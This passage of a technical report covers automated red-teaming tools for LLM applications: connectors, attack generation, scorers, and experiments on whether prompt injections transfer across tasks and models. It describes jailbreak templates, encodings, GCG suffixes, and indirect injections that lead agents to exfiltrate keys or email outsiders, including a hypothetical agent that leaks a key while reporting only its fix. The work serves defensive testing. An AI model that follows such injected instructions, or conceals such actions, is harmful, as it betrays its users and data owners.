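| call_target | Every turn, replacing the two functions above | Sends the attack and assembles the answer |

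The platform calls the login function first and keeps the token for the lifetime stated in the script. Palo Alto Networks' *Troubleshoot a Custom Target Adapter* advises stating slightly less than the true lifetime, in case the two computers' clocks disagree, so the team enters 3,500 seconds instead of 3,600. The session function then sends the token to the chatbot, which returns an identifier, such as T-417.

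For each turn, call_target opens the WebSocket with the token and sends the attack along with T-417. The chatbot sends "Your policy covers", then "burst pipes, but not", then "gradual leaks", each in a message of type "chunk", followed by a message of type "done". The script joins the three pieces, closes the connection and returns one sentence to the platform. On the next turn it sends T-417 again, and the chatbot retrieves the earlier conversation.

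The team has to return the identifier through the platform's session storage, because the platform reloads the script on every turn and wipes its ordinary variables. If T-417 is kept in an ordinary variable, it will be gone by the second turn. The script may then crash, which at least exposes the mistake. If it opens a new session instead, the multi-turn attack continues against a chatbot that has no record of the first turn.

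The sample WebSocket code in Palo Alto Networks' *Build a Custom Target Adapter* follows nearly the same steps. It stops reading when "done" arrives, but it doesn't check that "done" arrived before returning an answer. If the server closes the connection normally after the second piece, the script returns "Your policy covers burst pipes, but not" as a complete answer. The team adds a check that reports an error if "done" is missing. In OpenAI's real-time voice interface, the final signal sometimes fails to arrive, so PyRIT's connector instead waits for a grace period after the audio ends and then accepts what it has received.

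According to Palo Alto Networks' *Multi-Turn Conversations*, the platform runs multi-turn attacks only if the customer enables them for that target, and the setting is off by default. If the team leaves it off, every conversation in the scan will last one turn, even if the session handling is correct.

### What a common interface leaves out

A connector that treats every target alike can use only the features they all share, which often excludes control of the conversation history. PyRIT's HTTPTarget, for example, does not manage history even when the application could accept it. According to PyRIT's documentation, attacks such as PAIR and TAP, two published methods that use one model to refine attacks against another, often need a target whose system prompt and history the tester can edit. An attack may, for instance, delete a refusal from the history before trying again.

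A connector that keeps a conversation's history can't always edit it. PyRIT's connector for Microsoft Copilot logs in through an automated browser and sends consistent session identifiers, so Copilot retains earlier turns. But the history stays on Microsoft's server, where the tester can't inspect or change it. Tarnwick's chatbot also keeps its history out of the tester's reach. Attacks that edit the conversation will therefore run against the bare model but not the chatbot, so comparing the two systems' overall scores would be unfair. Missing these attacks matters less when testing the chatbot on its own, because an outside attacker can't edit the server's history either.

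Newer versions of PyRIT make these differences explicit. Each connector declares what its target can do, each attack declares what it needs, and the tool compares the two before the attack starts. If the target lacks a required capability, the tool either raises an error or adapts the conversation, for example by combining the earlier turns into one message. It never adapts an attack that needs an editable history. Adaptation lets more attacks run, but testers should report adapted attacks separately because a model may respond differently to a transcript inside one message than to a real sequence of turns.

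Most generic connectors also return only text. With Palo Alto Networks' template, the tool uses only the passage marked {RESPONSE} to determine whether an attack succeeded, so it can miss an email that an agent sends. Retrieved documents are lost for the same reason, as the document assistant's "sources" field was earlier. Promptfoo's connector can keep such a field for scoring if the application returns it. If the application doesn't, its developers would have to add a test mode or give the tester access to the logs.

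Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* describes a testing tool that works with fewer systems but has more information about each attack. Strands is an open-source kit for building agents, and its testing component is designed for agents that run in the same program as the tester. This lets the model that judges each attack read the record of tool calls as well as the conversation. That would be ideal for Tarnwick's coding agent if Tarnwick had built it with Strands. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, however, most teams with agents in production had written their own agent code.

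As a compromise, call_target in a custom adapter could fetch the agent's tool log after each turn and add it to the reply text, so that the scorer receives both. Tarnwick could do this for the coding agent, whose logs it controls, but not for the HR assistant. The added text would also need a consistent layout across agents, or a scorer written for one would misread another's log.

Testing for indirect prompt injection also requires a way to plant the hostile text. PyRIT defines a target as any place where the tester can send a prompt, including a SharePoint folder that an AI application will read later. The toolkit has one connector that saves each attack as a file in Microsoft's cloud storage and another that uploads files to a web address. To test Tarnwick's document assistant, the team would use one connector to plant a contract and a second to ask the question that leads the assistant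 to it. The team would have to wait for the search index to update between the two steps, and remove the contract afterwards so that no claims handler finds it.

Attaching a file to a chat message is not an adequate substitute, because the user supplies the file deliberately and the test skips the search step. Palo Alto Networks' tool can send PDF files this way, which tests whether the model obeys text inside a document.

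### Failures that look like safe answers

A connector can fail in ways that produce no error. Suppose Tarnwick sends its chatbot 500 single-turn attacks, one after another, at 12 seconds each, and that the true success rate is 10%. The scan takes 100 minutes, but the login token expires after 60. The first 300 attacks reach the chatbot and about 30 succeed. The other 200 get the reply "Please log in again", which contains nothing harmful, and the scorer marks them as safe. The tool reports 30 out of 500, or 6%. In general, if every undelivered attack counts as safe,

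reported rate = true rate × share of attacks delivered.

So a connector that delivers nothing gives the chatbot a perfect result.

When a login has expired, a web server normally returns the status code 401 and a short message. Promptfoo's HTTP connector accepts every status code unless the tester specifies which ones are valid, so the message can reach the scorer as though the chatbot had written it. Other failures leave the reply empty. The generic connector in AVISE, another testing tool, looks up the answer under a field name that the tester supplies. If the response has no such field, the connector returns an empty value and raises no error. If a software update renamed an application's "answer" field to "output", every reply would therefore be empty, and the application could seem completely secure.

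Truncation is harder to notice because the reply looks normal. An attack might get the chatbot to say it will check the claim and then reveal another customer's details. If the connection closes after the first sentence, the scorer receives only a harmless reply. Longer attacks are also more likely to hit a connection fault. If each turn has an independent 2% chance of failing, an eight-turn conversation has about an 85% chance (0.98⁸) of finishing intact, so multi-turn attacks would seem less effective than they are.

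However, when an application's filter stops a harmful answer, the attack has failed and should stay in the denominator of the success rate. If 10 of 100 attacks succeed, the model refuses 50 and the filter stops 40, the success rate is 10%. A tool that treats the filtered replies as errors and leaves them out would report 10 out of 60, or 16.7%.

Telling the two apart requires knowledge of the particular target. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Error Signals*, the platform can't recognise filtered replies in general, because many applications send them with status code 200, which normally means success. Whoever writes the adapter has to identify them and raise the right signal. If a login expires, the platform logs in again and retries once. If it hits a rate limit, it waits and then retries. It records a filtered reply as filtered and doesn't retry. The company calls filter detection the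 most valuable of these signals.

Even when a tool records errors correctly, its users can calculate the wrong attack success rate. In an example from Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, three attacks succeed, two fail and one ends in an error. The tool excludes the error and reports 60% (three out of five). But it also stores a "passed" value for each attack, which is always true for an attack that ends in an error. A dashboard built from this field will show 50% (three out of six), so the documentation tells users to read a different field.

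Inspect is the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *Scoring Policy* separates verdicts, errors and cases where the scorer could not reach a verdict, and only verdicts count towards the average. An empty reply normally counts as a verdict with a value of zero. This suits an exam, where a blank answer earns no marks, but in a security test where 1 means that the attack succeeded, zero means that the target resisted, even if the connector lost the reply. By default, averaging over repeated runs also removes the label that distinguishes a missing answer from a wrong one.

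Checks before the scan catch some of these problems. Palo Alto Networks' *Test and Validate a Custom Target Adapter* requires customers to send a real prompt to the target and get a reply before they can activate an adapter. This would reveal a wrong address or a missing password, but not a token that expires an hour later. Testers can cover that case by mixing harmless questions with known answers into the scan. For example, Tarnwick could ask for the claims department's phone number after every 25 attacks. If the number were missing from a reply, the team would repeat the attacks sent since the last correct answer.

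A second check tests whether the target remembers the conversation. The tester mentions an invented reference number in one turn and asks for it in the next. The connector should also check replies, rejecting unexpected status codes and streams without an end marker, and someone should investigate any scan with many blank or identical replies. The report can then state how many attacks the tool attempted, how many reached the target and how many received a verdict. Readers need all three numbers to tell whether the application is secure or the connector was broken.

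### Common protocols for agents

Standard protocols could remove some of this work, and two are already in use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises how an application connects to outside tools and data. Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025, standardises how one agent gives another a task and receives the result. Neither was designed for security testing, but each helps with a different part of it.

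The Agent2Agent protocol could simplify the connection. An agent that supports it publishes its skills, address and login requirements, so one connector could in principle reach many agents. But the protocol is designed to let agents cooperate without revealing their internal reasoning or tools, so a tester who connects this way would still not see the tool calls.

MCP sits between the agent and its tools. A tester can replace a tool's MCP server with a substitute that returns a document containing an indirect injection and logs every request the agent sends it. This method doesn't deliver the user's message to the agent, and it misses any tool the agent reaches without MCP, such as a command it runs directly on the computer.

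MCP has spread widely, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all support it. Agent2Agent also has many corporate backers and now belongs to the Linux Foundation, but a company's backing doesn't show how many of its deployed agents accept the protocol. Testing tools have been slower to use either protocol to connect to the systems they test. Neither appears among Palo Alto Networks' connection methods or in PyRIT's published list of targets from before version 0.14. A tester could still write custom code for an Agent2Agent endpoint, since its messages can travel over ordinary web connections.

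The Agent Interaction Communication Language, which Ma and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is the only one of the three designed mainly for testing. A session begins with a message in which each agent declares its identity, version and capabilities, much as PyRIT's connectors do on the target's behalf. The language has separate message types for storing and recalling information, and every message identifies the context it belongs to. A tester could use these features to check that one attack left nothing in the agent's memory that might affect the next.

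The language's error messages would help testers tell a broken connection from a refusal. Because the language gives messages a fixed encoding, a company could use records from live use in its regression tests. The tests would reproduce the inputs exactly, though a model might still answer them differently. Developers would need extra software to translate ordinary language into the format. Ma and colleagues illustrate the language with a weather query but report no trial on a deployed application, and they say their approach still needs validation through experiments and engineering practice.

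## Tool designs: reusable attacks and scoring

Once a connector works, the tool needs attacks to send through it and a scorer to judge the replies. An attack that requires no information about the target can be run against almost any target, but it can't exploit anything specific to that target. Tools therefore offer attacks ranging from fixed lists to ones that a model writes for a single application.

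### Static suites

garak organises its attacks into probes, each of which tries to elicit one kind of weakness. garak now has more than 190 of them. Many are static suites, and a single run can send thousands of prompts. Setup takes minutes, because the tester supplies nothing beyond the connector settings. Static suites are also the easiest attacks to repeat. If Tarnwick runs the same list in March and June, a change in the result comes from the target or from chance. As garak's *FAQ* explains, the tool collects several replies to each prompt for this reason.

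garak's *Writing a Probe* gives thirty prompts as a reasonable minimum, because the tool reports a percentage for each probe. Thirty is not many. If all thirty attacks fail, the true success rate could still be 9.5%, since at that rate thirty independent attempts would all fail one time in twenty. garak also compares each result with those of a set of reference models, which its maintainers choose to be recent, varied in size and from several providers. A target that resists 70% of attacks looks weak if the reference models average 90% and strong if they average 40%. When the maintainers update the set, new results become harder to compare with old ones.

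Fixed lists also become less useful over time. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *garak* that developers fix the problems a well-known list exposes, and that the list may end up in the training data of later models. Scores then rise while less of the list resembles current attacks.

Some ready-made attacks are tailored to particular models. *Harmful Content Generation*, part of the manual for the testing tool Giskard, lists a fixed set of questions that models should refuse, alongside GCG suffixes, which are strings of characters that an algorithm has optimised to make a model comply. The algorithm normally needs the model's weights, so a stored suffix was usually optimised on a different model and may not work on the target. garak can generate new suffixes instead, but this takes more computing time and changes the list of attacks.

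### Templates and transformations

Promptfoo recounts that users of Clyde, a chatbot Discord launched in 2023, got forbidden content by wrapping the request in a role-play about a grandmother. The role-play is a technique that can carry many different goals, and most tools now store techniques and goals separately. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes templates with a placeholder where the toolkit inserts a request. Combining twenty templates with fifty requests gives 1,000 attacks, and each new template adds fifty more. Promptfoo's *Architecture* likewise separates plugins, which supply the goals, from strategies, which deliver them.

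Tarnwick could use one set of templates on all four systems, but it would need different goals for each. Some goals don't suit a given technique, so garak lets whoever writes the technique exclude them. Templates are as repeatable as a static suite if the tester records which combinations ran.

Transformations change the form of an attack but not its goal. garak calls them buffs, and PyRIT calls them converters. They can encode a request in Base64 or Morse code, swap its letters for similar-looking symbols, paraphrase it, translate it or turn it into an image. The attacker hopes the model will still understand the request but its safety training, or the application's filter, won't catch it.

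Transformations can be applied to any text, but not every target can handle the result. A small model that can't read Morse code will answer with nonsense, and the tool will record a successful defence. The target may also not accept images. Replies can come back encoded or in another language, and the tool then has to convert them before scoring. PyRIT keeps the original and converted versions of each message so that testers can inspect both.

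Simple encodings need no setup and give the same output every time. Other transformations depend on additional software. garak's buff for less widely used languages needs an account with the translation service DeepL, and its paraphrasing buff runs a small language model on the tester's own computer. A translation service's output may change between runs, so testers who want to repeat a test should save the translated prompts. garak's *Translation Support* says that many of the tool's classifiers exist mainly in English and that translation can make a scan much longer.

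Developers also reuse attack designs from other tools. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* documents a family of PyRIT tests modelled on garak's encoding probes. If a target resists encoded requests in both tools' tests, the second result adds less evidence than a result from an independently designed test would.

### Attacker models

In an adaptive attack, another model usually reads the target's reply and writes the next attempt. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by the security firm NVISO, describes the common arrangement of three models: the target, an attacker and a grader.

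Derczynski and colleagues built an early attacker for garak. They took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model, kept the exchanges that ended in toxic replies, and trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the human side. In five-turn conversations, the attacker drew toxic replies from all seven models they tried, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. Developers have long since replaced these models. The attacker needs only the target's replies, but it is trained to provoke toxic ones, so a tester who wants to extract salaries would need a different attacker. Users can retrain it on attacks that succeeded in their own scans, but its results are then no longer comparable with earlier ones.

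A larger model can take its goal from a written instruction. Lopez Munoz and colleagues had GPT-4o attack Gandalf, a game by Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password through ten increasingly difficult levels. GPT-4o extracted the passwords for the first four. The attack was partly tailored to the game. The instruction told GPT-4o that the chatbot thought it was a wizard and kept no memory of earlier messages, and it suggested a way to disguise the password. The researchers also wrote a connector and scorers for the game.

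Giskard and Promptfoo both offer the multi-turn attacks Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and approaches the goal in small steps, and GOAT, in which an attacker model switches between techniques as the conversation develops. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* claims that multi-turn methods routinely add 70–90% more successful attacks, but gives no data for this. Multi-turn methods require a connector that preserves the conversation.

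Tests that use an attacker model are hard to repeat because each run produces new attacks. If the attack success rate against a chatbot falls from 8% in March to 5% in June, either the chatbot has improved or the attacker happened to write weaker attacks. Replaying the March conversations helps only partly, because the chatbot may answer the first message differently, and the attacker's second message would then no longer fit. A replay is still a useful check on a repair, and Strands Agents' *Red teaming* recommends keeping successful attacks as a regression suite.

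Extra models also cost money. Promptfoo estimates that a single run costs from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a preview feature, built on garak, that limits the cost by using each attack method only on requests that no earlier method got through. It sends requests unaltered first, then with a hostile system prompt, then in translation, and finally through TAP, the attacker-model method that PyRIT also offers.

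This order affects what the results mean. Suppose the target complies with 20 of 100 plain requests, then 40 of the remaining 80 under a hostile system prompt, 10 of 40 in translation and 15 of 30 under TAP. The tool reports an attack success rate of 85%. The hostile system prompt and TAP each succeeded half the time, but the tool tried TAP only on requests for which every earlier method had failed, so these rates can't be used to rank the two methods. The system-prompt attacks also matter little for Tarnwick's chatbot, since its customers can't replace the system prompt.

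### Attacks written for one application

The most tailored attacks start from a description of the application. In Promptfoo, the tester writes this description, called the "purpose", chooses plugins and strategies, and has a model generate matching attacks. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications* estimates that generating the attacks takes about five minutes and running them about fifteen. Those times don't include writing the description. Microsoft's *Red Team*, a guide to using Promptfoo from a Microsoft tool, recommends stating who the user is, which data the user may and may not see, which actions the user may and may not take, and which systems the agent can reach. For Tarnwick's HR assistant, someone would have to ask the personnel department which records a line manager can open, and the department may not have a single answer.

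Testers can also turn a company rule into attacks. One example in Promptfoo's *Policy Plugin* is a ban on refunds outside the return window without a manager's exception code. The plugin generates requests that use urgency, ambiguity or claims of authority to try to get the application to break the rule. A rule needs to state what it protects and what exceptions it allows, because one like "Respect customer privacy" gives too little detail for generating attacks and scoring responses.

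Promptfoo saves the generated attacks to a file, which testers can run again after a model change. Like any static test suite, the file is repeatable but becomes outdated as the application's tools and rules change. Generating new attacks avoids this but makes the new score harder to compare with the old one.

garak's Agent Breaker probe does something similar for agents. It reads the agent's purpose and tools from a file, looks for a weakness in each tool and makes up to five attempts per tool by default. Each attempt opens a new conversation and builds on the earlier failures. If the file lists no tools, the probe asks the agent what it has. This saves setup, but an agent may leave out a tool or invent one, and the probe would presumably never attack a tool that the agent failed to mention.

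Indirect injections need another kind of tailoring, because someone has to get them into the application's data. Microsoft released RAMPART, a framework built on PyRIT, in May 2026 so that developers could write security tests for their own agents. According to *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (Microsoft, 2026), an injection that works on one system will often work on a customer-service agent or coding assistant "with minor variations". Microsoft has tested many products but gives no figures for this claim. Even if the text needs few changes, the developer has to supply the component that plants it and cleans up afterwards.

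### Five kinds of scorer

Suppose Tarnwick's security team puts a dummy access key in the coding agent's repository and hides an instruction in a code comment to upload the key to an outside address. A programmer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent uploads the key, fixes the test and replies, "The test now passes. I can't confirm that the others do." Different scorers would rate this attack differently.

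| Scorer | Evidence it uses | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | The reply | Safe, because it finds "I can't" |
| Trained classifier for toxic text | The reply | Safe |
| Model as judge | The reply and a description of the application | Safe, unless the tester adds the tool log |
| Search for the planted key | The reply | Safe, because the key isn't in it |
| Check for the forbidden action | The agent's commands or network traffic | Breach |

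String matching comes in two forms with opposite errors. Some of garak's detectors (its term for scorers) look for a sign of success, such as a marker that the jailbreak told the model to print. They miss a successful attack if the reply lacks the marker. Other scorers, such as the keyword evaluator in IBM's *Evaluators Reference*, the manual for its ARES testing tool, look for signs of refusal. If a tool counts every reply without a refusal as a success, it will count "Please log in again" as a successful attack. Both forms take little compute and always give the same verdict on the same text.

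One garak detector checks whether the software packages a model recommends exist in a public registry, because an attacker could register a name the model invented and fill the package with malware. If someone registers the name between two scans, the same answer fails the first scan and passes the second, even though it is now more dangerous because users can install the package.

garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the project measures its detectors against labelled replies. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real failures, recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags, and

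F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 100 replies are real failures and a detector flags 50 replies, 45 of them correctly, its precision is 90%, its recall 45% and its F1 score 0.6. garak's developers caution that a low F1 score may not mean a string matcher is faulty, because it does exactly what its pattern specifies. The 55 missed failures still matter to someone relying on the report.

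A trained classifier recognises a type of content instead of particular words, so it can score text from any application. Derczynski and colleagues scored their attacker model with a small classifier trained on toxic comments, and counted any reply rated above 0.5 as toxic. A classifier's accuracy still depends partly on the model being tested, because new models phrase things in new ways. The garak researchers acknowledge that measuring a detector precisely may require labelled replies from each model.

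A model acting as judge can take the application into account. Promptfoo uses GPT-5 by default and gives it the tester's description of the application along with the reply. Writing that description is most of the setup work, and Promptfoo says that too little detail in it is the top cause of false flags. Microsoft's *API Reference* notes that RAMPART's judge can reach different verdicts on the same evidence unless the tester keeps its settings constant. The judge may also be a hosted model that its provider will eventually retire, and changing judges can shift every score even if the targets stay the same.

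Judges differ in the verdicts they allow. Red Hat's judge sorts replies as complied, rejected, alternative (such as a partial answer) or other. If the target returns an error code, Red Hat's tool skips the judge and records a rejection, so an expired login would make the target look secure. garak's judge for Agent Breaker counts partial success as success if its confidence is high enough. It also bases its verdict on the agent's reply, so a false report of having run a command could be scored as a breach.

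Planting a secret for the attack to reveal removes most of the interpretation from scoring. Akka's *Evaluator reference*, the manual for another agent toolkit, describes one scorer that searches replies for secrets the tester has configured and another that looks for a marker planted by a hidden instruction. Tarnwick could add a fictional employee with a salary of £83,417 to its salary file. If that number appears in the customer chatbot's replies, it almost certainly came from the file. Not finding it is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because the chatbot could write the number in a form the search doesn't match. In the Gandalf experiment, the chatbot spelled out one password with a space between the letters. An exact search would have missed it, but PyRIT's model judge recognised it. Testers also need permission to plant the secret, which for the bought-in HR assistant may mean asking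 the supplier.

Checking the agent's actions gives the strongest evidence because it tests for the harm directly and doesn't require interpreting the reply. In RAMPART, a test can check whether the agent called its email tool with the attacker's address as recipient, or whether a web request went to the attacker's server. This can still overstate the damage, since a permission system may block a call after the agent makes it, so records of side effects are needed to show whether the call took effect.

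These checks are also the hardest to reuse. One agent may have a tool called "send_email", another "dispatch_message", and Tarnwick's coding agent could send the key with any of a dozen command-line programs. Someone has to find the names for each agent, even if the tester can already read its log. A check on network traffic covers all the programs but requires access to the network records. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, likewise says that when testing with PyRIT, confirming effects on a system requires additional records from the agent framework, the tools or the cloud environment.

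Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* has developers declare one of three levels of visibility: tool calls and side effects, tool calls only, or text only. With text only, the tool-call check returns "not detected" whatever the agent did. RAMPART relies on a later stage of the test to adjust for this. If a tester reused the check in another testing tool without that stage, the HR assistant would pass every time.

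Checks of an agent's actions also need to be repeated. RAMPART can require an agent to be safe in a minimum share of runs. Microsoft's sample code sets the minimum at 80% over three runs, so all three must be safe, since two out of three is 67%. An agent that leaks the key in one run out of five would still pass about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

### Why a scorer needs the owner's policy

Suppose Tarnwick's tool receives the reply "Her salary is £61,400." This is a breach if it comes from the customer chatbot or if the HR assistant gives it to a colleague, but it may be the correct answer if the HR assistant gives it to a payroll officer. A scorer given only the reply must score it the same way each time, so it will be wrong in at least one case. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show which application replied or who asked.

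Derczynski and colleagues argue that an attack presupposes some knowledge of what the application's builder intended: "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode." They conclude that it would be pointless to treat results from garak, their own general scanner, as a benchmark, since the same behaviour can matter in one setting and not in another. Their argument also undermines any ranking of applications based on one default scan.

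Toolmakers share the scoring system and let each application's owner set the rules. The sample description in Promptfoo's *About the Grader* distinguishes basic, HR and executive users. It specifies that the current user is a basic employee, who may read the holiday policy but not information about colleagues. Owners can also override the default rules. In one example, a financial company requires its chatbot to discuss funds by name but forbids it to recommend buying them. Microsoft's *Overview* explains that RAMPART's checks report only whether something happened, so the same check for a tool call can count against an agent in an attack and in its favour in a test of normal work.

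The owner's rules can also be incomplete. Promptfoo's policy scorer passes a refusal or an irrelevant answer unless the rule explicitly requires a response, so a chatbot that refused every question would pass a policy that only lists prohibitions.

Some failures, though, seem wrong whatever the application is for. Almost no owner wants an agent to follow instructions on a web page to send data to an outsider. IBM similarly divides the attacks in its agent-testing tool into those based on the agent's own instructions and those that don't depend on them. If enough important failures are wrong in any application, a general scorer could do much of the scoring.

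However, testers need to define "outsider." Tarnwick sends claim files to independent loss adjusters every day, so a scorer that flagged every outside address would flag ordinary business. Testers can avoid this by choosing the goal themselves. If they invent an address that belongs to nobody Tarnwick deals with and mention it only in the hidden instruction, any message to that address is a failure in all four systems. The test still follows the garak researchers' principle, because it relies on a rule that almost every owner would endorse without having written it down.

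The same scorer can therefore work across applications for attacks designed around such a rule, provided the tester can see the action. It won't catch the chatbot promising a payout that the policy excludes, or the HR assistant answering a legitimate question for the wrong person. Those failures involve no strange address or planted marker, so the tester needs a written policy for each application to find them.

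### Intents in garak

garak's developers have since begun to build policies into the tool. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes the feature as experimental and incomplete as of July 2026. Its basic unit is the intent, a behaviour that garak tries to elicit. Intents come from a tree of model behaviours with four branches, called Chat, Tasks, Meta and Safety. Under Safety, for example, there is a category for toxicity and within it an entry for hate speech. A policy marks behaviours as allowed, forbidden or undecided, and an entry without a mark of its own takes that of its parent.

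A new type of probe in garak applies one technique to many intents. For example, the grandmother role-play can run against every behaviour under Safety, and the report shows which combinations of technique and intent succeeded. garak selects detectors by intent, so it can score the same technique with different detectors. Some intents have no detector yet, and a setting controls whether the scan includes those intents.

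garak can also test how a target behaves without any attack. Suppose a model writes hate speech in response to 30 of 100 plain requests and 35 of 100 role-plays. A scan that used only the role-plays would give a rate of 35%, although role-playing may have added only five percentage points. garak calls its record of behaviour without an attack the observed policy, and it can list the differences between this record and another policy.

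The owner has to supply that second policy. If the HR assistant shows salaries to anyone who asks, an observed policy covering this behaviour would mark it as allowed. By default, a tester gets the whole Safety branch for every target, much as in an ordinary scan. The tree also focuses on behaviours from published attacks and from discussions of how models should behave, so it probably contains few of an insurer's own rules.

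A preview feature from Red Hat lets owners add categories to garak's intents by writing a name and a description, from which a model generates the test requests. Red Hat's sample categories for an invented bank include questions about the chief executive's pay and customers' reports of suspected fraud. The judge checks whether the chatbot complied or refused, so the fraud category makes sense only for a bank that wants such reports refused, and many banks would want a chatbot to handle them.

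garak's policies also assign one value to each behaviour for the target as a whole. Tarnwick would need one policy for payroll staff and another for everyone else, and would have to scan the HR assistant once under each kind of login.

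## Controlled experiments: do attacks carry over

A testing tool can reuse an attack by sending the same text to a new target, or by running the same search again to find new text. Researchers have measured how well each approach works, mostly with indirect prompt injection against agents. Most of the models they used date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger ones, so the patterns in the results are a better guide than the exact percentages.

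### Reusing an injection on new tasks

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares two attack methods in AgentDojo, a test environment where an agent works with simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks who else will attend an event, and the calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger. When the agent has finished, a program inspects the simulated environment and counts the attack as successful only if the email was sent.

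The researchers paired five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four domains, for a total of 80 pairs. They used two attack methods. GCG, the white-box algorithm behind the optimised strings that some tools store, puts 15 tokens before the attacker's goal and 15 after it, then swaps tokens over 800 steps to make the model more likely to agree to the goal. TAP only needs to send queries. An attacker model (GPT-5 in the main experiments) writes several injections, a judge model scores the agent's response to each from 1 to 10, and the attacker model writes new versions of the best ones.

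With each method, the researchers made some injections for a single pair and others for reuse. For a single pair, the search looks for the text *a* that maximises

P(*y* | *s*, *a*),

which is the probability that the model gives the response *y* that the attacker wants when it reads *a* together with everything else in its context, *s*. For a reusable injection, the search maximises the sum of these probabilities over *k* training pairs:

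P(*y*₁ | *s*₁, *a*) + P(*y*₂ | *s*₂, *a*) + … + P(*y*ₖ | *s*ₖ, *a*).

Here *k* was 18, and *a* was a wrapper that fits around any attacker's goal. TAP cannot access the probabilities, so it uses the judge's average score instead. The researchers took the training pairs from three domains and kept the fourth, Travel, for testing.

On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, reusable TAP injections succeeded in 45.2% of trials, about the same as injections written for one pair (44.6%). For GCG, the rates were 24.1% and 23.0%. Some of this success owed little to either method, because the attacker's goal with no wrapper worked about 25% of the time in the Slack domain and about 20% in Banking. It almost never worked in the other two domains.

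GPT-5 was much harder to attack. Reusable TAP injections succeeded in 4.7% of trials and single-pair injections in 4.5%. Over four independent searches, however, the reusable injections succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs (24 of 80), compared with about 14% for single-pair injections. Since the average success rates were similar, the reusable injections were less reliable on the pairs where they worked.

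On Qwen3-4B, reusable TAP injections did nearly as well in the Travel domain as in the domains used for training. On GPT-5 they never succeeded in Travel, although they had worked on unfamiliar combinations of tasks inside the three training domains. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the search had adapted to those domains. Travel may also be harder to attack, since plain instructions rarely worked there even on Qwen3-4B. Either way, a wrapper that Tarnwick developed against its customer chatbot might fail against its document assistant even if both ran on the same strong model, and that failure would be little evidence that the assistant is secure.

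*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu et al., 2025) reports better results on unseen tasks. Its tool adapts fuzzing, a method of testing software with large numbers of altered inputs. The tool starts from known injection templates and has a small model shorten, expand, rephrase or combine them. It favours versions that succeed often or that succeed on a task where every earlier version failed. Against an AgentDojo agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini, the tool's best prompts succeeded on 71% of the tasks used in the search and 65% of unseen tasks. AgentDojo's handcrafted injections succeeded on 38% and 34%.

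The unseen tasks came from the same four domains as the others, so AgentVigil's evaluation included no test like Travel. Its success rates also can't be compared directly with the 45.2% for TAP, because AgentVigil counts a task as broken if any of its five best prompts works. Five prompts that each succeeded independently on 19% of tasks would together break 65% of them (1 − 0.81⁵).

### Moving an injection to another model

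Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 in a paper whose title called such attacks "universal and transferable". That claim concerned jailbreaks of the models of the time. To see whether it holds for agents, Hofer and colleagues took 20 task pairs on which GCG strings had worked against Qwen3-4B and sent the same strings to seven other models.

| Target | Strings made for one pair | Reusable strings |
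|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

Choosing pairs on which the strings had already worked makes the rates higher than they would be for all 80 pairs, which makes the failure on GPT-5 and Claude more striking. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between models, since Qwen3-235B has almost 60 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B and still followed between a quarter and a third of the injections. The Qwen models share their maker's training methods and design, which the strings seem to exploit.

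According to the paper's abstract, attacks optimised on small open models do not transfer to frontier models like GPT-5, but this was tested only with GCG strings, which are mostly meaningless fragments. TAP writes readable English, which might transfer better, though some indirect evidence suggests it wouldn't transfer well from a weak model to a strong one. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP often succeeded at the first attempt by imitating an official override, but GPT-5 tended to ignore such claims of authority. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary document content, or presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user.

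AgentVigil's prompts are also readable. Its abstract reports "strong transferability" across models, but the detailed results are more mixed. Wang, Siu and colleagues tuned one set of prompts on o3-mini in AgentDojo and another on GPT-4o in VWA-adv, a test environment for agents that use websites. They then tried both sets on other models, with tasks not used in the tuning.

| Environment | Target | Handcrafted injections | AgentVigil |
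|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini (source) | 34% | 65% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o (source) | 44% | 59% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% |
| VWA-adv | Gemini 2 Flash | 50% | 67% |
| VWA-adv | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

The tuned prompts kept their advantage on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet they did worse than the handcrafted injections in both environments, and on GPT-4o they did worse in AgentDojo. A company that tuned its attacks on o3-mini and then tested an agent built on Claude with them would have found fewer flaws than with the list that comes with AgentDojo. The researchers suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simpler injections.

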